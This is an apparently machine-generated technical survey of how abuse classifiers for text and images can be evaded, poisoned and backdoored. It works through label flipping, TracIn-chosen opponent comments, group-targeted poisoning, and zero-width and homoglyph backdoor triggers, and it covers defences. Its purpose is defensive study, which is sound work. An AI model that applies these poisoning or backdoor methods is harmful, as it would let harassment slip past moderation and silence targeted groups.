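# Adversarial attacks on text and image cyberharassment classifiers: data poisoning, backdoors and evasion by small perturbations

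## How abuse classifiers work and where an attacker can reach them

Cyberharassment covers both cyberbullying, which targets a person, and cyberhate, which attacks a group over its race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. *AI-Cybersecurity Education Through Designing AI-based Cyberharassment Detection Lab* (Okpala, Vishwamitra et al., 2024) cites a 2019 Cyberbullying Research Center finding that 37% of middle and high school students had been bullied online at some point. Large platforms receive far more posts than their moderators could read, so they use abuse classifiers, which are machine-learning models that label a message, image or meme as abusive or harmless.

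An adversarial attack deliberately causes an abuse classifier to fail. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples the model learns from. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that teaches the model to give a label the attacker has chosen whenever a certain word or mark, called the trigger, appears. In evasion, the attacker slightly changes the post without changing the model.

### One message or a whole session

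Most abuse classifiers assess one post at a time, but definitions of cyberbullying consistently include repetition and an imbalance of power, according to *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, a survey by Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026). Neither shows in a single comment. "Nice haircut" under one photograph is a compliment or a passing remark, but the same words from the same four classmates under every photograph for a month can be bullying. Hate speech and merely rude or offensive language, by contrast, can appear in a single sentence. Huang and colleagues note that many computational studies label single posts for offensiveness and treat the result as cyberbullying.

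A session classifier takes the whole thread as input. In *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media*, Yi and Zubiaga (2022) describe a collection from the video site Vine in which each session consisted of a video, its likes and at least 15 comments. This was enough for a human annotator to judge whether the abuse was repeated and who had more power. The system in *Improving Cyberbully Detection with User Interaction* (2020) also models how users in a session interact over time, and assigns one label to the whole session.

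An attacker can get past a model that judges single posts with one disguised message, but a model that judges whole sessions still has the other comments as evidence. Sessions also give the attacker more to change, such as the timing of comments or the number of accounts that post them. *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting Adversarial Cyberbullying and Hate Speech* (Azumah, Elsayed and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack by Grolman and colleagues that fooled hate-speech detectors by altering users' behaviour without changing the wording of their tweets. Session data are also scarce, because labelling a whole thread takes more work than labelling a post. Of the ten datasets that Yi and Zubiaga examined, only three consist of sessions and follow a rigorous definition of bullying. The largest of the three has 4,813 items, compared with 534,950 in the largest collection of single posts.

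### From post to decision

A program called a tokenizer first splits a comment such as "Sam, you are a total clown" into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers learned in training. Words with similar uses have similar vectors. A neural network, now usually a transformer, combines the vectors, so "clown" is represented differently after "you are a" than next to "circus". The last layer reduces the result to one score between 0 and 1.

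A threshold turns the score into a decision. Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for comment sections, rejects comments that score above 0.8 by default, though the site's owner can change that value. If the clown comment scores 0.86, the plugin rejects it. An edit that lowers the score to 0.79 gets the comment published, and Sam still reads the same insult.

On this path the outsider controls the characters of the comment. Azumah and colleagues group the possible changes by whether they affect letters, words, sentences, or a mixture. Changes to letters matter more than one might expect because of the tokenizer. Its list of common words doesn't include "clwon", so it breaks the word into fragments whose vectors may carry little of the insult, while a human reader still sees "clown". This weakness was one reason for redesigning Perspective, the free toxicity-scoring service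 run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* schedules the service for closure at the end of 2026. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) dropped the fixed list and started from bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Their model learns how to group the bytes, in blocks of one to four, before the transformer processes them. A misspelling then disturbs a few bytes instead of replacing a whole token. They report better results on disguised text and add that work to improve models against such attacks is ongoing.

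Suppose an image classifier is given a photograph, 1,200 pixels wide and 900 high, in which someone mocks a classmate with a gesture. The software first shrinks it to the fixed size the network requires, commonly 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so the resized image contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The software then normalises them by subtracting an average from each number and dividing by the typical spread, which keeps all inputs on a similar scale. The network, such as the widely used ResNet, passes the numbers through many layers of filters. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to shapes and objects. As with the text model, the result is a score that is compared with a threshold. Some detectors also use other information from the picture. *Enhancing AI-Centered Social Cybersecurity Education through Learning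 Platform Design* (Vishwamitra, Okpala and colleagues, 2025) describes the ADVANCE teaching labs, in which students combine the raw image features with body pose and facial expression, which separate programs extract.

An outside attacker controls every pixel of an image before uploading it. Pixel values are finely graded, so the attacker can shift thousands of them by amounts too small to see. Text does not allow this, because a letter is either changed or not. However, the attacker does not control how the platform processes the image, and resizing or compression can erase a carefully calculated change before it reaches the classifier.

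A meme needs both paths at once. In a photo of an empty chair captioned "Sam's fan club", neither the chair nor the words are harmful alone. Huang and colleagues point out that the abuse in such a post can lie in the relation between image and caption. A typical detector therefore runs optical character recognition, software that reads lettering off an image, and sends the recovered words down the text path and the pixels down the image path. It then joins the two resulting vectors, a step called fusion, and a final layer scores the combination. An attacker can alter the picture, the wording or the look of the lettering. If the recognition software misreads the caption, the text path receives the wrong words, and the detector can fail even though both of its networks work as designed.

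It is unclear whether using both image and text makes a detector more resistant to attack. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute (NIST, 2025) cites some papers in which combined models resist attacks better and others in which an attacker defeats them by altering the image and text together.

A newer option is to prompt a general-purpose large language model to classify a post as abusive or not. Huang and colleagues find gains on sarcasm and long conversations, but also that the verdicts change with the wording of the prompt and the version of the model. An outside attacker still controls the content of the post.

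### Where the examples and labels come from

During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network's scores agree with the labels on a large set of examples. Whoever supplies the examples or the labels can therefore influence what the model later counts as abuse.

Crowd workers labelled at least six of the ten datasets in the survey by Yi and Zubiaga, who warn that untrained annotators may look for swear words instead of bullying. Honest annotators also disagree. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people's own experience of harassment correlates with whether they rate a comment as toxic. A training set thus contains many disputable labels even without an attack, which probably makes a modest number of malicious labels harder to detect.

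Perspective shows how an outsider might reach a classifier's training data. Lees and colleagues trained its production model on 38 million records derived from comments that client sites had sent to the service for scoring. Anyone who could comment on such a site could, in principle, have put text into that pool. Controlling the labels would have been harder. Google's published interface description includes a function to "suggest comment scores as training data", and Azumah and colleagues relay a warning from Hosseini and colleagues that user feedback makes poisoning possible. But a suggestion could not simply have become a label in the 38 million records, because human annotators working offline supplied all of those labels.

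### What the attacker controls and what the attacker knows

Poisoning happens before or during training, while evasion happens after it. NIST defines poisoning as an attack in which the attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data. Some attackers can also set the labels. Others can only contribute examples that someone else will label correctly, a harder case called clean-label poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the attacker must plant a trigger in the training data and later include it in the post they want the classifier to miss. Evasion requires control only over the post, which any user has.

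An attacker's knowledge of a classifier can vary independently of what they control. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate which change to the input lowers the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. NIST places grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption that researchers use mainly to test a system against the worst case, but it holds when a platform runs a freely downloadable model, because anyone can obtain the parameters.

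What a black-box attacker can do depends heavily on what the system returns. A public scoring service returns a number, so the attacker can try a change, see whether the score has dropped from 0.86 to 0.84, and continue from there. An ordinary user of a platform learns only whether the post stayed up. Some attacks work from labels alone, and NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to send to a scoring service, but the approach looks much less practical against a platform that suspends accounts after a few removals.

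The attacker can avoid most of those queries by training a stand-in, called a surrogate model, attacking it with full knowledge of how it works, and then posting the result on the real platform. If the attack also works on the platform's classifier, it is said to transfer.

The nearest evidence NIST offers on how often real harassers use such elaborate methods comes from a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. Their makers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. Fraudsters have money at stake, so people who insult classmates are unlikely to be more sophisticated.

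### Two kinds of error

A classifier can miss abuse (a false negative), which harms the target, or flag harmless speech (a false positive), which harms the speaker, whose post disappears. Lowering the threshold for flagging a post reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The score gives little guidance on where to set that threshold. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Perspective's scores correspond neither to the severity of a comment nor to the share of annotators who would object to it.

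The same people often suffer both errors. Hartmann and colleagues collect cases in which Perspective flagged replies that argued against hate, slurs that a group had reclaimed, and, in an early version, the sentence "I am a gay man". Yi and Zubiaga observe that bullying victims swear back. A model that judges one message at a time may well flag the victim's reply and pass the politely worded taunt that provoked it.

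Most attackers want false negatives. A harasser who wants to silence someone would prefer false positives, but evasion is of little use because the harasser cannot edit the victim's posts. Poisoning could cause false positives by training the model to treat a harmless word that the victim's group often uses as a sign of abuse.

### Counting success

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 abusive comments and the classifier catches 800. Its recall, the share of abuse it finds, is 80%. An attacker then alters the comments, and the classifier misses 400 of the 800 it caught before.

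The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs that the model mislabels as the attacker intended. If a classifier caught 800 of 1,000 abusive comments before an attack and misses 400 of those 800 afterwards, the success rate on the 800 is 50%, and recall has fallen from 80% to 40%. A paper that counts every abusive comment the classifier now misses would add the 200 it had missed all along and report 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. By that count, an attacker who did nothing would score 20%. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which comments were counted.

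A success also presupposes that the altered comment still works as an insult. Scrambling every letter would fool the classifier and the victim alike.

Clean accuracy is the share of correct labels on inputs that nobody has tampered with. If the example also included 9,000 harmless comments and the classifier wrongly flagged 450 of them, it would label 800 + 8,550 of 10,000 comments correctly, a clean accuracy of 93.5%. That is only 3.5 percentage points better than a program that flags nothing, which would reach 90%. This imbalance is realistic. In eight of the ten datasets that Yi and Zubiaga list, bullying makes up less than 30% of the items, and in the dataset from the question-and-answer site Formspring it makes up only 8%.

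Evasion does not affect clean accuracy, because it does not change the model. A well-made backdoor barely affects it, since ordinary comments do not contain the trigger. An operator who checks only clean accuracy will therefore find nothing wrong.

Results on a live service also depend on when they were measured. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing each update. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, with no attacker involved. Two attacks on the same service, measured a year apart, may have faced quite different models.

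## Poisoning the training data with false labels and chosen examples

In label flipping, the simplest form of poisoning, the attacker changes some of the training labels but not the texts. For example, the attacker might label "Sam, you are a total clown" as harmless. A dishonest annotator could do this, as could an employee with access to the label file. The model learns from the false labels as it does from the true ones, so the trained classifier gives similar insults lower harassment scores.

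Random label flips do less damage than one might expect. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, with 5, 10 or 20% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. At 20%, the accuracy of logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. Random errors follow no consistent pattern, so a vote among many trees probably averages most of them out.

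An attacker who chooses which labels to flip does more harm than one who flips them at random, and the best choice depends on how the classifier is trained. At each training step, the algorithm computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how the error would change if that parameter grew. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. In logistic regression, an example with input numbers x, label y (1 for abusive, 0 for harmless) and current score p contributes (p − y)x to the gradient. Changing its label from 1 to 0 therefore adds x to the gradient, and the reverse change subtracts x.

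Let g be the gradient that honest labels would have produced. The attacker computes g · x for every example under their control, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The most damaging labels to flip are those of the abusive examples with the most negative g · x and the harmless examples with the most positive, because these flips turn the training step furthest from the honest direction. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that this selection is the best possible for any single training step when the system averages the gradients of all examples. In the paper's experiments on standard image collections, chosen flips did much more damage than the same number of random ones, and altering 5% of the labels was enough to lower accuracy or make training unstable.

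The attacker in that study, however, sees the model's parameters at every step and picks new labels each time. This fits a malicious participant in training spread over many computers better than an annotator, who labels each comment once. One finding does apply to annotation. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi distinguish the share of examples the attacker can reach from the share of those the attacker flips, and find that the first can matter more. A labelling contractor who handles half of a platform's data and flips a tenth of those labels may therefore do more harm than one who handles a twentieth and flips them all, though both alter 5% of the total.

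### What overall accuracy hides

The digits in the experiment by Khan and Abusaqer come in ten classes of similar size, so damage shows up in overall accuracy. Overall accuracy can hide damage to an abuse classifier because abuse is much rarer than harmless talk. In the toxic-comment data from the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, 16,225 of 159,571 texts are toxic, so a model that labels every text harmless is still 89.8% accurate.

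Dahme (2025) states in *Poisoned Acoustics* that an attack that destroys the detection of one class, and changes nothing else, can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data. Dahme's experiment used traffic recordings, 84% of them of cars and 2.7% of trucks. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of all the records, made the classifier mistake 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

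The poisoning rate is low partly because it is calculated over the whole training set. The set contained only about 182 trucks, so the 48 flips corrupted 26% of them. Some of the preprint's figures are also hard to reconcile. It lists a run with 192 flipped trucks, more than the training set contained. And if the clean model had recognised its trucks, losing 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet the reported accuracy did not change. The bound itself is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on the experiment.

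The bound for the Kaggle data is 10.2 points, and an operator who compares each new model with the last would notice a drop anywhere near that size. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would have to target a smaller part of the abuse. The classifier from the earlier example catches 800 of the 1,000 abusive comments in a set of 10,000 and has an accuracy of 93.5%. If 50 of those 800 comments mock people who stammer, and the attacker flips enough labels to make the model miss all 50, accuracy falls to 93.0% and recall from 80% to 75%. An operator could easily attribute both changes to chance, and would need a separate count for comments about stammering to see that the model no longer caught any of the abusive ones.

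Dahme recommends checking each class separately with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the class). This is much better than overall accuracy, but it works only for categories the operator thought to measure.

### Getting one message through

Targeted poisoning tries to change the label a classifier gives to a single message. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) describes it as a game. The victim collects clean training data, the attacker changes some of the labels, and the victim trains a model on the result. The attacker wins if the model gives the label they want to one particular input that was not in the training data. The attacker knows what kind of model the victim uses but not its weights or how the victim trains it.

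Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025), in *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, apply the idea to misogynistic comments. They search the existing training data for comments that push the classifier towards the wrong answer on the target, and add more of these. They write no new poison and use no trigger phrase.

The search relies on TracIn, a method that estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Call the training example z, the target z′, and the model's error on an example its loss, ℓ. One training step on z changes the parameters w by −η∇ℓ(w, z), where ∇ℓ is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on the target by η times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these reductions over versions of the model saved during training:

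TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)

A positive total means that training on z helped the model get the target right, while a negative total means that it pushed the target's prediction the wrong way, in which case z is called an opponent.

A classifier that only counts words shows how opponents arise. Suppose the target is "Back to your knitting, girls", which is abusive (label 1) and currently scores 0.7. Its gradient is (0.7 − 1)x′, or −0.3x′. The training data also contain "The girls finished their knitting", a harmless comment (label 0) that scores 0.4, so its gradient is 0.4x. The comments share two words, so the dot product of their gradients is −0.3 × 0.4 × 2 = −0.24. With a learning rate of 0.1, the influence is −0.024. One more training step on the harmless comment lowers the target's score from 0.70 to about 0.68. "Typical girls", labelled abusive with a score of 0.6,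 shares one word with the target and has an influence of +0.012, so training on it works against the attacker.

The knitting comment is correctly labeled. It counts as an opponent because it resembles the insult but is harmless. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes the general mechanism behind such clean-label attacks. In a region where two classes are equally common, a model trained on many extra examples of one class may learn to assign the whole region to that class. Carelessly labeled comments are even more useful to the attacker. When an annotator has wrongly marked a comment that closely resembles the target as harmless, the comment has a large gradient because the model's score disagrees with its label.

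A single extra copy has little effect, and each further copy has less, because the model soon scores the copied comment as harmless and has little left to learn from it. Meanwhile, other examples keep pushing the target's score back up. An attacker would therefore do better with several different opponents. Enneifer and colleagues add opponents either word for word or as paraphrases. A program that removes duplicates can easily find exact copies, but it would miss a paraphrase such as "The girls have completed their knitting", which still shares the words that matter.

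Earlier attacks of this kind left more obvious traces. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) used an algorithm to produce its poisoned texts. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) reproduces some of the output, in which "a delightful coming-of-age story" has become "a delightful coming rockedof-age stories". An annotator would probably notice the garbled wording, whereas a real comment from the same forum as all the others gives no such reason for suspicion.

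On two datasets, Enneifer and colleagues found that a small fraction of malicious inputs may be enough to make the model misclassify the target, with little change in its performance on other comments. The attack also worked on models other than the one used to select the opponents. An outsider would usually need it to transfer in this way, because TracIn requires a model's parameters and gradients, and without them the opponents have to be selected on a surrogate.

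An attack's average success rate may not apply to a particular message. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that existing evaluations average over randomly selected targets. An average of 60%, for instance, could mean that the attack almost always works on borderline comments and almost never on blatant ones. The word-count example suggests that this is likely, because a comment scoring 0.55 needs a much smaller change in score than one scoring 0.95. A harasser with a specific message in mind would want to know whether it is borderline or blatant.

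The attacker must also know the wording of the target in advance, get the opponents into the training data and wait until the platform retrains. Hardly anyone would do this for a single taunt, but it makes more sense for a slogan that a whole community intends to post thousands of times. An outsider only needs to contribute text that honest annotators will label correctly, as commenters on Perspective's client sites could in principle have done. But the outsider cannot control which comments the operator selects for training.

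### Turning the classifier against a group

According to *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025), users of the /pol/ board on the anonymous forum 4chan tried to poison Perspective in 2016 by writing the names of technology companies in place of slurs. If annotators recognize such a code, the model may learn that "Google" is an insult and flag people who merely mention the company. If they take the words literally, hate speech enters the training data labeled as harmless.

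*FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to cause false positives against one group. The attacker is an insider, such as someone a rival company has planted at the platform, who has the training data and knows the type of classifier but not its weights. The attacker first selects the harmless posts linked to a minority group, such as tweets linked to women. The attacker then takes a random share of these posts, inserts a short marker such as "bb" into each one and changes its label to abusive. The platform trains on the altered posts together with all the others, which are unchanged.

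Liang and colleagues measured the harm using overall accuracy and two gaps between groups. The demographic-parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of posts the model flags. The equal-opportunity gap is the same difference among truly abusive posts only, which makes it a difference in recall. One dataset consisted of 16,672 comments from the Jigsaw data, 27.4% of them toxic, grouped by race. The other consisted of 6,883 tweets, 17.4% of them sexist, grouped by gender. BERT, a language model from Google, or HateBERT, a version adapted to abusive language, turned each text into a vector, which a small network then classified. A third system added a procedure meant to reduce bias. The figures are averages over five runs.

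| Data and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Always answering "harmless" | Parity gap before | Parity gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, BERT | 0.7355 | 0.6518 | 0.726 | 0.0149 | 0.0202 |
| Jigsaw, HateBERT | 0.7589 | 0.6601 | 0.726 | 0.0171 | 0.0249 |
| Jigsaw, debiased BERT | 0.7269 | 0.6494 | 0.726 | 0.0106 | 0.1025 |
| Sexist Tweets, BERT | 0.8902 | 0.8376 | 0.826 | 0.0655 | 0.0830 |
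| Sexist Tweets, HateBERT | 0.8956 | 0.8393 | 0.826 | 0.0732 | 0.1274 |
| Sexist Tweets, debiased BERT | 0.8725 | 0.7516 | 0.826 | 0.1075 | 0.1922 |

The column for always answering "harmless" is calculated from the share of abusive posts. On the Jigsaw data, the unattacked BERT model beats this trivial strategy by one percentage point, and debiased BERT beats it by a tenth of a point. We can learn little from attacks on classifiers this weak about how a good one would fare. The tweets are a better test because the clean models score about 5 to 7 points above the trivial strategy on them.

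With ordinary BERT on Jigsaw, the attack increased the parity gap, the difference between the rates at which the model flags the two groups, by about a third, from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points. A rival method, PFML, reached 1.85 points compared with FABLE's 2.02, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs elsewhere in the paper. The debiased model's gap rose almost tenfold on Jigsaw and to 19 points on the tweets, so in this test, correcting for bias evidently gave no protection against false labels. The F1 score of 0.9314 reported for the unattacked HateBERT on the tweets must be an error or refer to something else, because with 17.4% abusive tweets and an accuracy of 0.8956, F1 for the abusive class cannot exceed about 0.77.

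Liang and colleagues also tested which posts have the most effect when poisoned. On Jigsaw, marking harmless posts linked to Black people as abusive produced a parity gap of 0.1122, and marking abusive posts linked to White people as harmless produced a gap of 0.0906. Marking harmless White-linked posts as abusive, or abusive Black-linked posts as harmless, left the gap below 0.04. Both effective changes make Black-linked posts look more abusive relative to White-linked posts in the training data, and the classifier learns this difference.

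The marker's contribution is less clear. The paper gives no separate results for posts with and without it, and Liang and colleagues describe it as noise that helps to skew predictions for the group. The false labels alone might account for most of the effect. Dahme made this comparison for the truck recordings, where the poisoned examples carried a visual mark. The model mistook 94.87% of trucks for cars whether or not the mark was present.

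The poisoning rate in *FABLE* is a share of the targeted subset (the harmless posts of the minority group), not of the whole training set. If 1,500 of 10,000 training posts belong to that subset, a rate of 10% means 150 posts, or 1.5% of the training data, and a rate of 50% means 7.5%. Liang and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 100% but do not say which one produced the main results.

They claim that the attack is hard to detect, but they tested no method for finding poisoned data. They argue only that human checks are expensive and that nobody would run a grammar checker without suspecting an attack. Their own results are evidence against the claim, because accuracy drops by 5 to 12 points, which an operator who compares the new model with the old one would see at once. Harmless posts are the majority, so overall accuracy falls quickly when a model starts to flag them, although the same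 imbalance protects other attacks.

### Larger models and larger datasets

Among large language models, which platforms are beginning to use for moderation, larger ones appear to be more vulnerable to poisoning. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 freely downloadable models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful. Some of these answered dangerous requests, some gave politically slanted answers, and some contained code with a security hole that appeared only when the prompt named a certain year.

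To account for initial differences between models, the researchers subtracted each model's score for the unwanted behaviour before training from its score afterwards. Larger models generally learned the behaviour faster, though the evidence for this was weakest for the year-dependent code. Google's Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend, and its larger models were probably more resistant. An earlier study with only three models had given mixed results.

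None of these experiments tested abuse classifiers. Bowen and colleagues left out label flipping because it applies mainly to classification, and they were studying models that write text. A large model may well learn from a few false labels as readily as it learned from a few slanted answers, but this is an extrapolation. The possibility is also less relevant to a platform that prompts a general model without training it on the platform's own moderation data.

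Researchers also disagree about whether an attack's success depends on the share of the dataset that is poisoned or on the absolute number of poisoned examples. An operator can dilute the poison with clean data only if the share matters. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post about experiments on language models, found that 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 and 6,000. That favours the share, contrary to earlier findings that had favoured the number. But 40% of the data were poisoned in both cases, far more than an outsider could hope to control. In a training set the size of Perspective's, which has 38 million records, poisoning 1% would take 380,000 comments, whereas a single determined person could supply a fixed number in the hundreds.

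### Filtering, auditing and robust training

Data filtering removes suspicious examples before training. A typical filter looks for texts that lie far from others with the same label, and it would catch garbled sentences and crude label flips. An attacker who expects such a filter can place several poisoned examples close together so that none stands out. Filtering seems unlikely to stop the method of Enneifer and colleagues, since the added comments are real ones or close paraphrases. For coded language, *Evolving Hate Speech Online* proposes looking for words that people use in the same way as known insults. If "Google" repeatedly appears where a slur normally would, the system can add it to the list for review.

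In a label audit, independent annotators check a sample of the labels, and the result depends on which posts they sample. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 posts with 150 harmless posts from one group falsely marked as abusive, the same group also has 400 posts that really are abusive. A random sample of 30 from the whole training set would most likely contain no false labels. A sample of 30 from the group's 550 posts marked as abusive would contain about eight, more than honest disagreement between annotators would normally explain. Operators should therefore audit each label separately within each group. Even a perfect audit won't detect attackers who poison the data with correctly labeled examples.

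Dahme suggests a technical defence against someone tampering with the labels after the annotators have finished. The operator computes and signs a digital fingerprint of the dataset, which changes if anyone alters a single label. The training program recomputes the fingerprint and stops if it differs from the signed one. This protects against an insider who edits the file, provided the insider cannot also sign a new version, but not against an annotator who enters false labels in the first place.

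Robust training is meant to limit the effect of any poison that gets through. The random forest in Khan and Abusaqer's study resisted random label flips well, but chosen flips are harder to resist. When many computers share the training, the operator can combine their gradients with a median or a trimmed mean, which ignore extreme values, instead of a plain average. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi designed their attack for the plain average, but it also worked against both alternatives and was nearly as effective as a well-known attack that manipulates the gradients directly. A simpler measure is to stop training early. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* found that this reduces the effect of poisoning but also lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, even if no attack occurs.

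Influence estimates can also help defenders. Once an operator finds an abusive post that the classifier should have caught, TracIn can rank the training examples that lowered the post's score, and someone can check who contributed them and when. Finding that post is hard, since the attacker chose it and the operator sees millions. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* uses influence estimates to find the target itself. A strongly negative influence doesn't prove an attack, because clean training data also contain opponents, and the comment about the girls who finished their knitting may be genuine rather than planted.

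## Backdoors in text classifiers

Targeted poisoning gets one message through, and the attacker must know its wording before the platform trains the classifier. A backdoor can work on any message that contains the trigger, including messages written after training. Suppose the trigger is the word "teapot". The classifier still rejects "Sam, you are a total clown", but it accepts "Sam, you are a total clown teapot" and most other insults with "teapot" added.

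The attacker wants the model to label ordinary comments correctly and to give triggered comments the attacker's label. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, combine the two aims into one quantity that training should make as small as possible:

Σᵢ ℓ(M(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(M(xⱼ ⊕ τ), yₜ)

Here M is the model and ℓ is again the loss. The left sum covers clean comments xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ. The right sum covers comments xⱼ after the attacker has inserted the trigger τ, and yₜ is the label the attacker wants, in this case "harmless".

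A model can make both sums small because they rarely conflict. In a classifier that gives each word a weight and converts the total into a score, a total of 1.8 for the clown comment gives a score of 0.86. If training gives "teapot" a weight of −6, adding the word lowers the total to −4.2 and the score to about 0.015. Comments without "teapot" keep their old scores, and they don't correct its weight during training because a comment adds nothing to the gradient for a word it does not contain. The effects of individual words are harder to separate in a neural network, but *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that large networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples without getting much worse on clean ones.

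The two sums do conflict if the trigger is common in ordinary text. Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) showed this in *BadNL*, using a verb tense as the trigger in film reviews. A rare tense ("will have been losing") worked almost every time. They then tried the present perfect. In one collection, where 44% of reviews contain that tense, the attack success rate and the clean accuracy both fell by about 10%. In a second collection, where only 5.3% do, the attack success rate fell by 0.5%.

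### Planting and using a trigger

The attacker picks a trigger that is rare in ordinary comments and easy to add to an insult, inserts it into some abusive comments and labels these harmless. Adding the trigger to harmless comments would do little, since the model can already label them correctly without it. The platform then trains the classifier on these comments as usual. Because the trigger is the one thing all the mislabelled insults have in common, the model learns to rely on it. Anyone who knows the trigger can then add it to an abusive post to get it labelled harmless.

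An outside attacker has difficulty controlling the labels. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who plants text on websites from which a developer later collects training data. But if the developer's annotators label that text, they will mark the teapot comment as abusive, and the backdoor will not form.

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the attacker's control over the training data matters, although on a different task. They trained a language model to grade chatbot answers from 1 to 5, poisoned 10% of its training data and counted how often it gave the top grade to 80 weak answers containing the trigger, a rare word. An attacker who could only add the trigger to training answers that had earned the top grade succeeded with one of the 80 weak answers. The success rate rose to 25% when the attacker could change the grades of randomly chosen training answers,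 and to 93.8% when the attacker could also choose which answers to alter. More control did not always help, since a trigger based on writing style succeeded more often when the poisoned answers were random (85%) than when the attacker chose them (62.5%). Without false grades, neither the style trigger nor one based on sentence structure worked at all.

*ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes backdoors that attackers trigger from those that ordinary users trigger unknowingly by writing a common word. In an abuse classifier, the second kind could silence people. If the name of a school chess club triggered the label "abusive", the platform would remove members' harmless posts that mention the club. This would be a narrower version of the harm to groups in *FABLE*.

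### What the model receives and what a moderator reads

The simplest trigger is a rare word, which the model receives as the same token every time. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, fixed triggers of this kind reached 100% success on one set of film reviews when the attacker copied 2% of the training sentences, altered and relabelled the copies, and added them to the training set. In the main runs, the attacker copied every sentence, so half of the final training set was poisoned, which no outsider could achieve. Rarer words worked slightly better, but a comment such as "Total clown teapot" looks stranger to a moderator, especially if a thousand comments end in "teapot".

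To make triggers less conspicuous, Chen and colleagues also tried replacing a word with a rare near-synonym chosen by a program, but this sometimes changed the meaning of the sentence. In one of their examples, a film that "offers a breath of the fresh air" became one that "denies" it. Such a change would make an attack on an abuse classifier pointless if it turned the insult into a compliment.

Other triggers are invisible. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, includes zero-width characters that a web page does not display. Chen and colleagues asked ten crowd workers to compare original and altered texts. The workers judged that texts with invisible characters kept their meaning best, as expected, since the two versions look identical on a screen. On the same film reviews, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough for attacks using these characters to succeed at least 90%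 of the time.

Homoglyphs, which Li and colleagues call homographs, have a similar effect. These are characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin letter e and its Cyrillic lookalike. If an attacker swaps in the Cyrillic letter in the word "are" in "Sam, you are a total clown", a moderator notices nothing. The tokenizer has no entry for the altered word and cannot build it from known fragments, so it substitutes a special token for unknown words. A typing error such as "clwon" usually has a milder effect, because the tokenizer can still split it into fragments.

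The unknown token makes a strong signal because it rarely occurs in ordinary English comments and is the same whichever word the attacker alters and whichever look-alike letter they use, so thousands of different edits become one trigger. The altered word doesn't have to be the insult, as it would if the attacker were using homoglyphs for evasion. The model still receives "clown" in full but labels the comment harmless. A model that reads bytes, such as the newer version of Perspective, has no unknown token, so the attack would lose this advantage. The attacker could probably still use one particular foreign letter as a rare pattern.

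Li and colleagues also built triggers that contain no strange characters or words. They gave a language model the beginning of a comment and used its continuation as the trigger. No two continuations are the same, so the classifier must learn something about the language model's style. To check this, they poisoned the training data with continuations about subjects such as law, religion and science, then tested the classifier with continuations about the military and monsters. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time when they poisoned 3% of the data and allowed continuations of up to 40 tokens.

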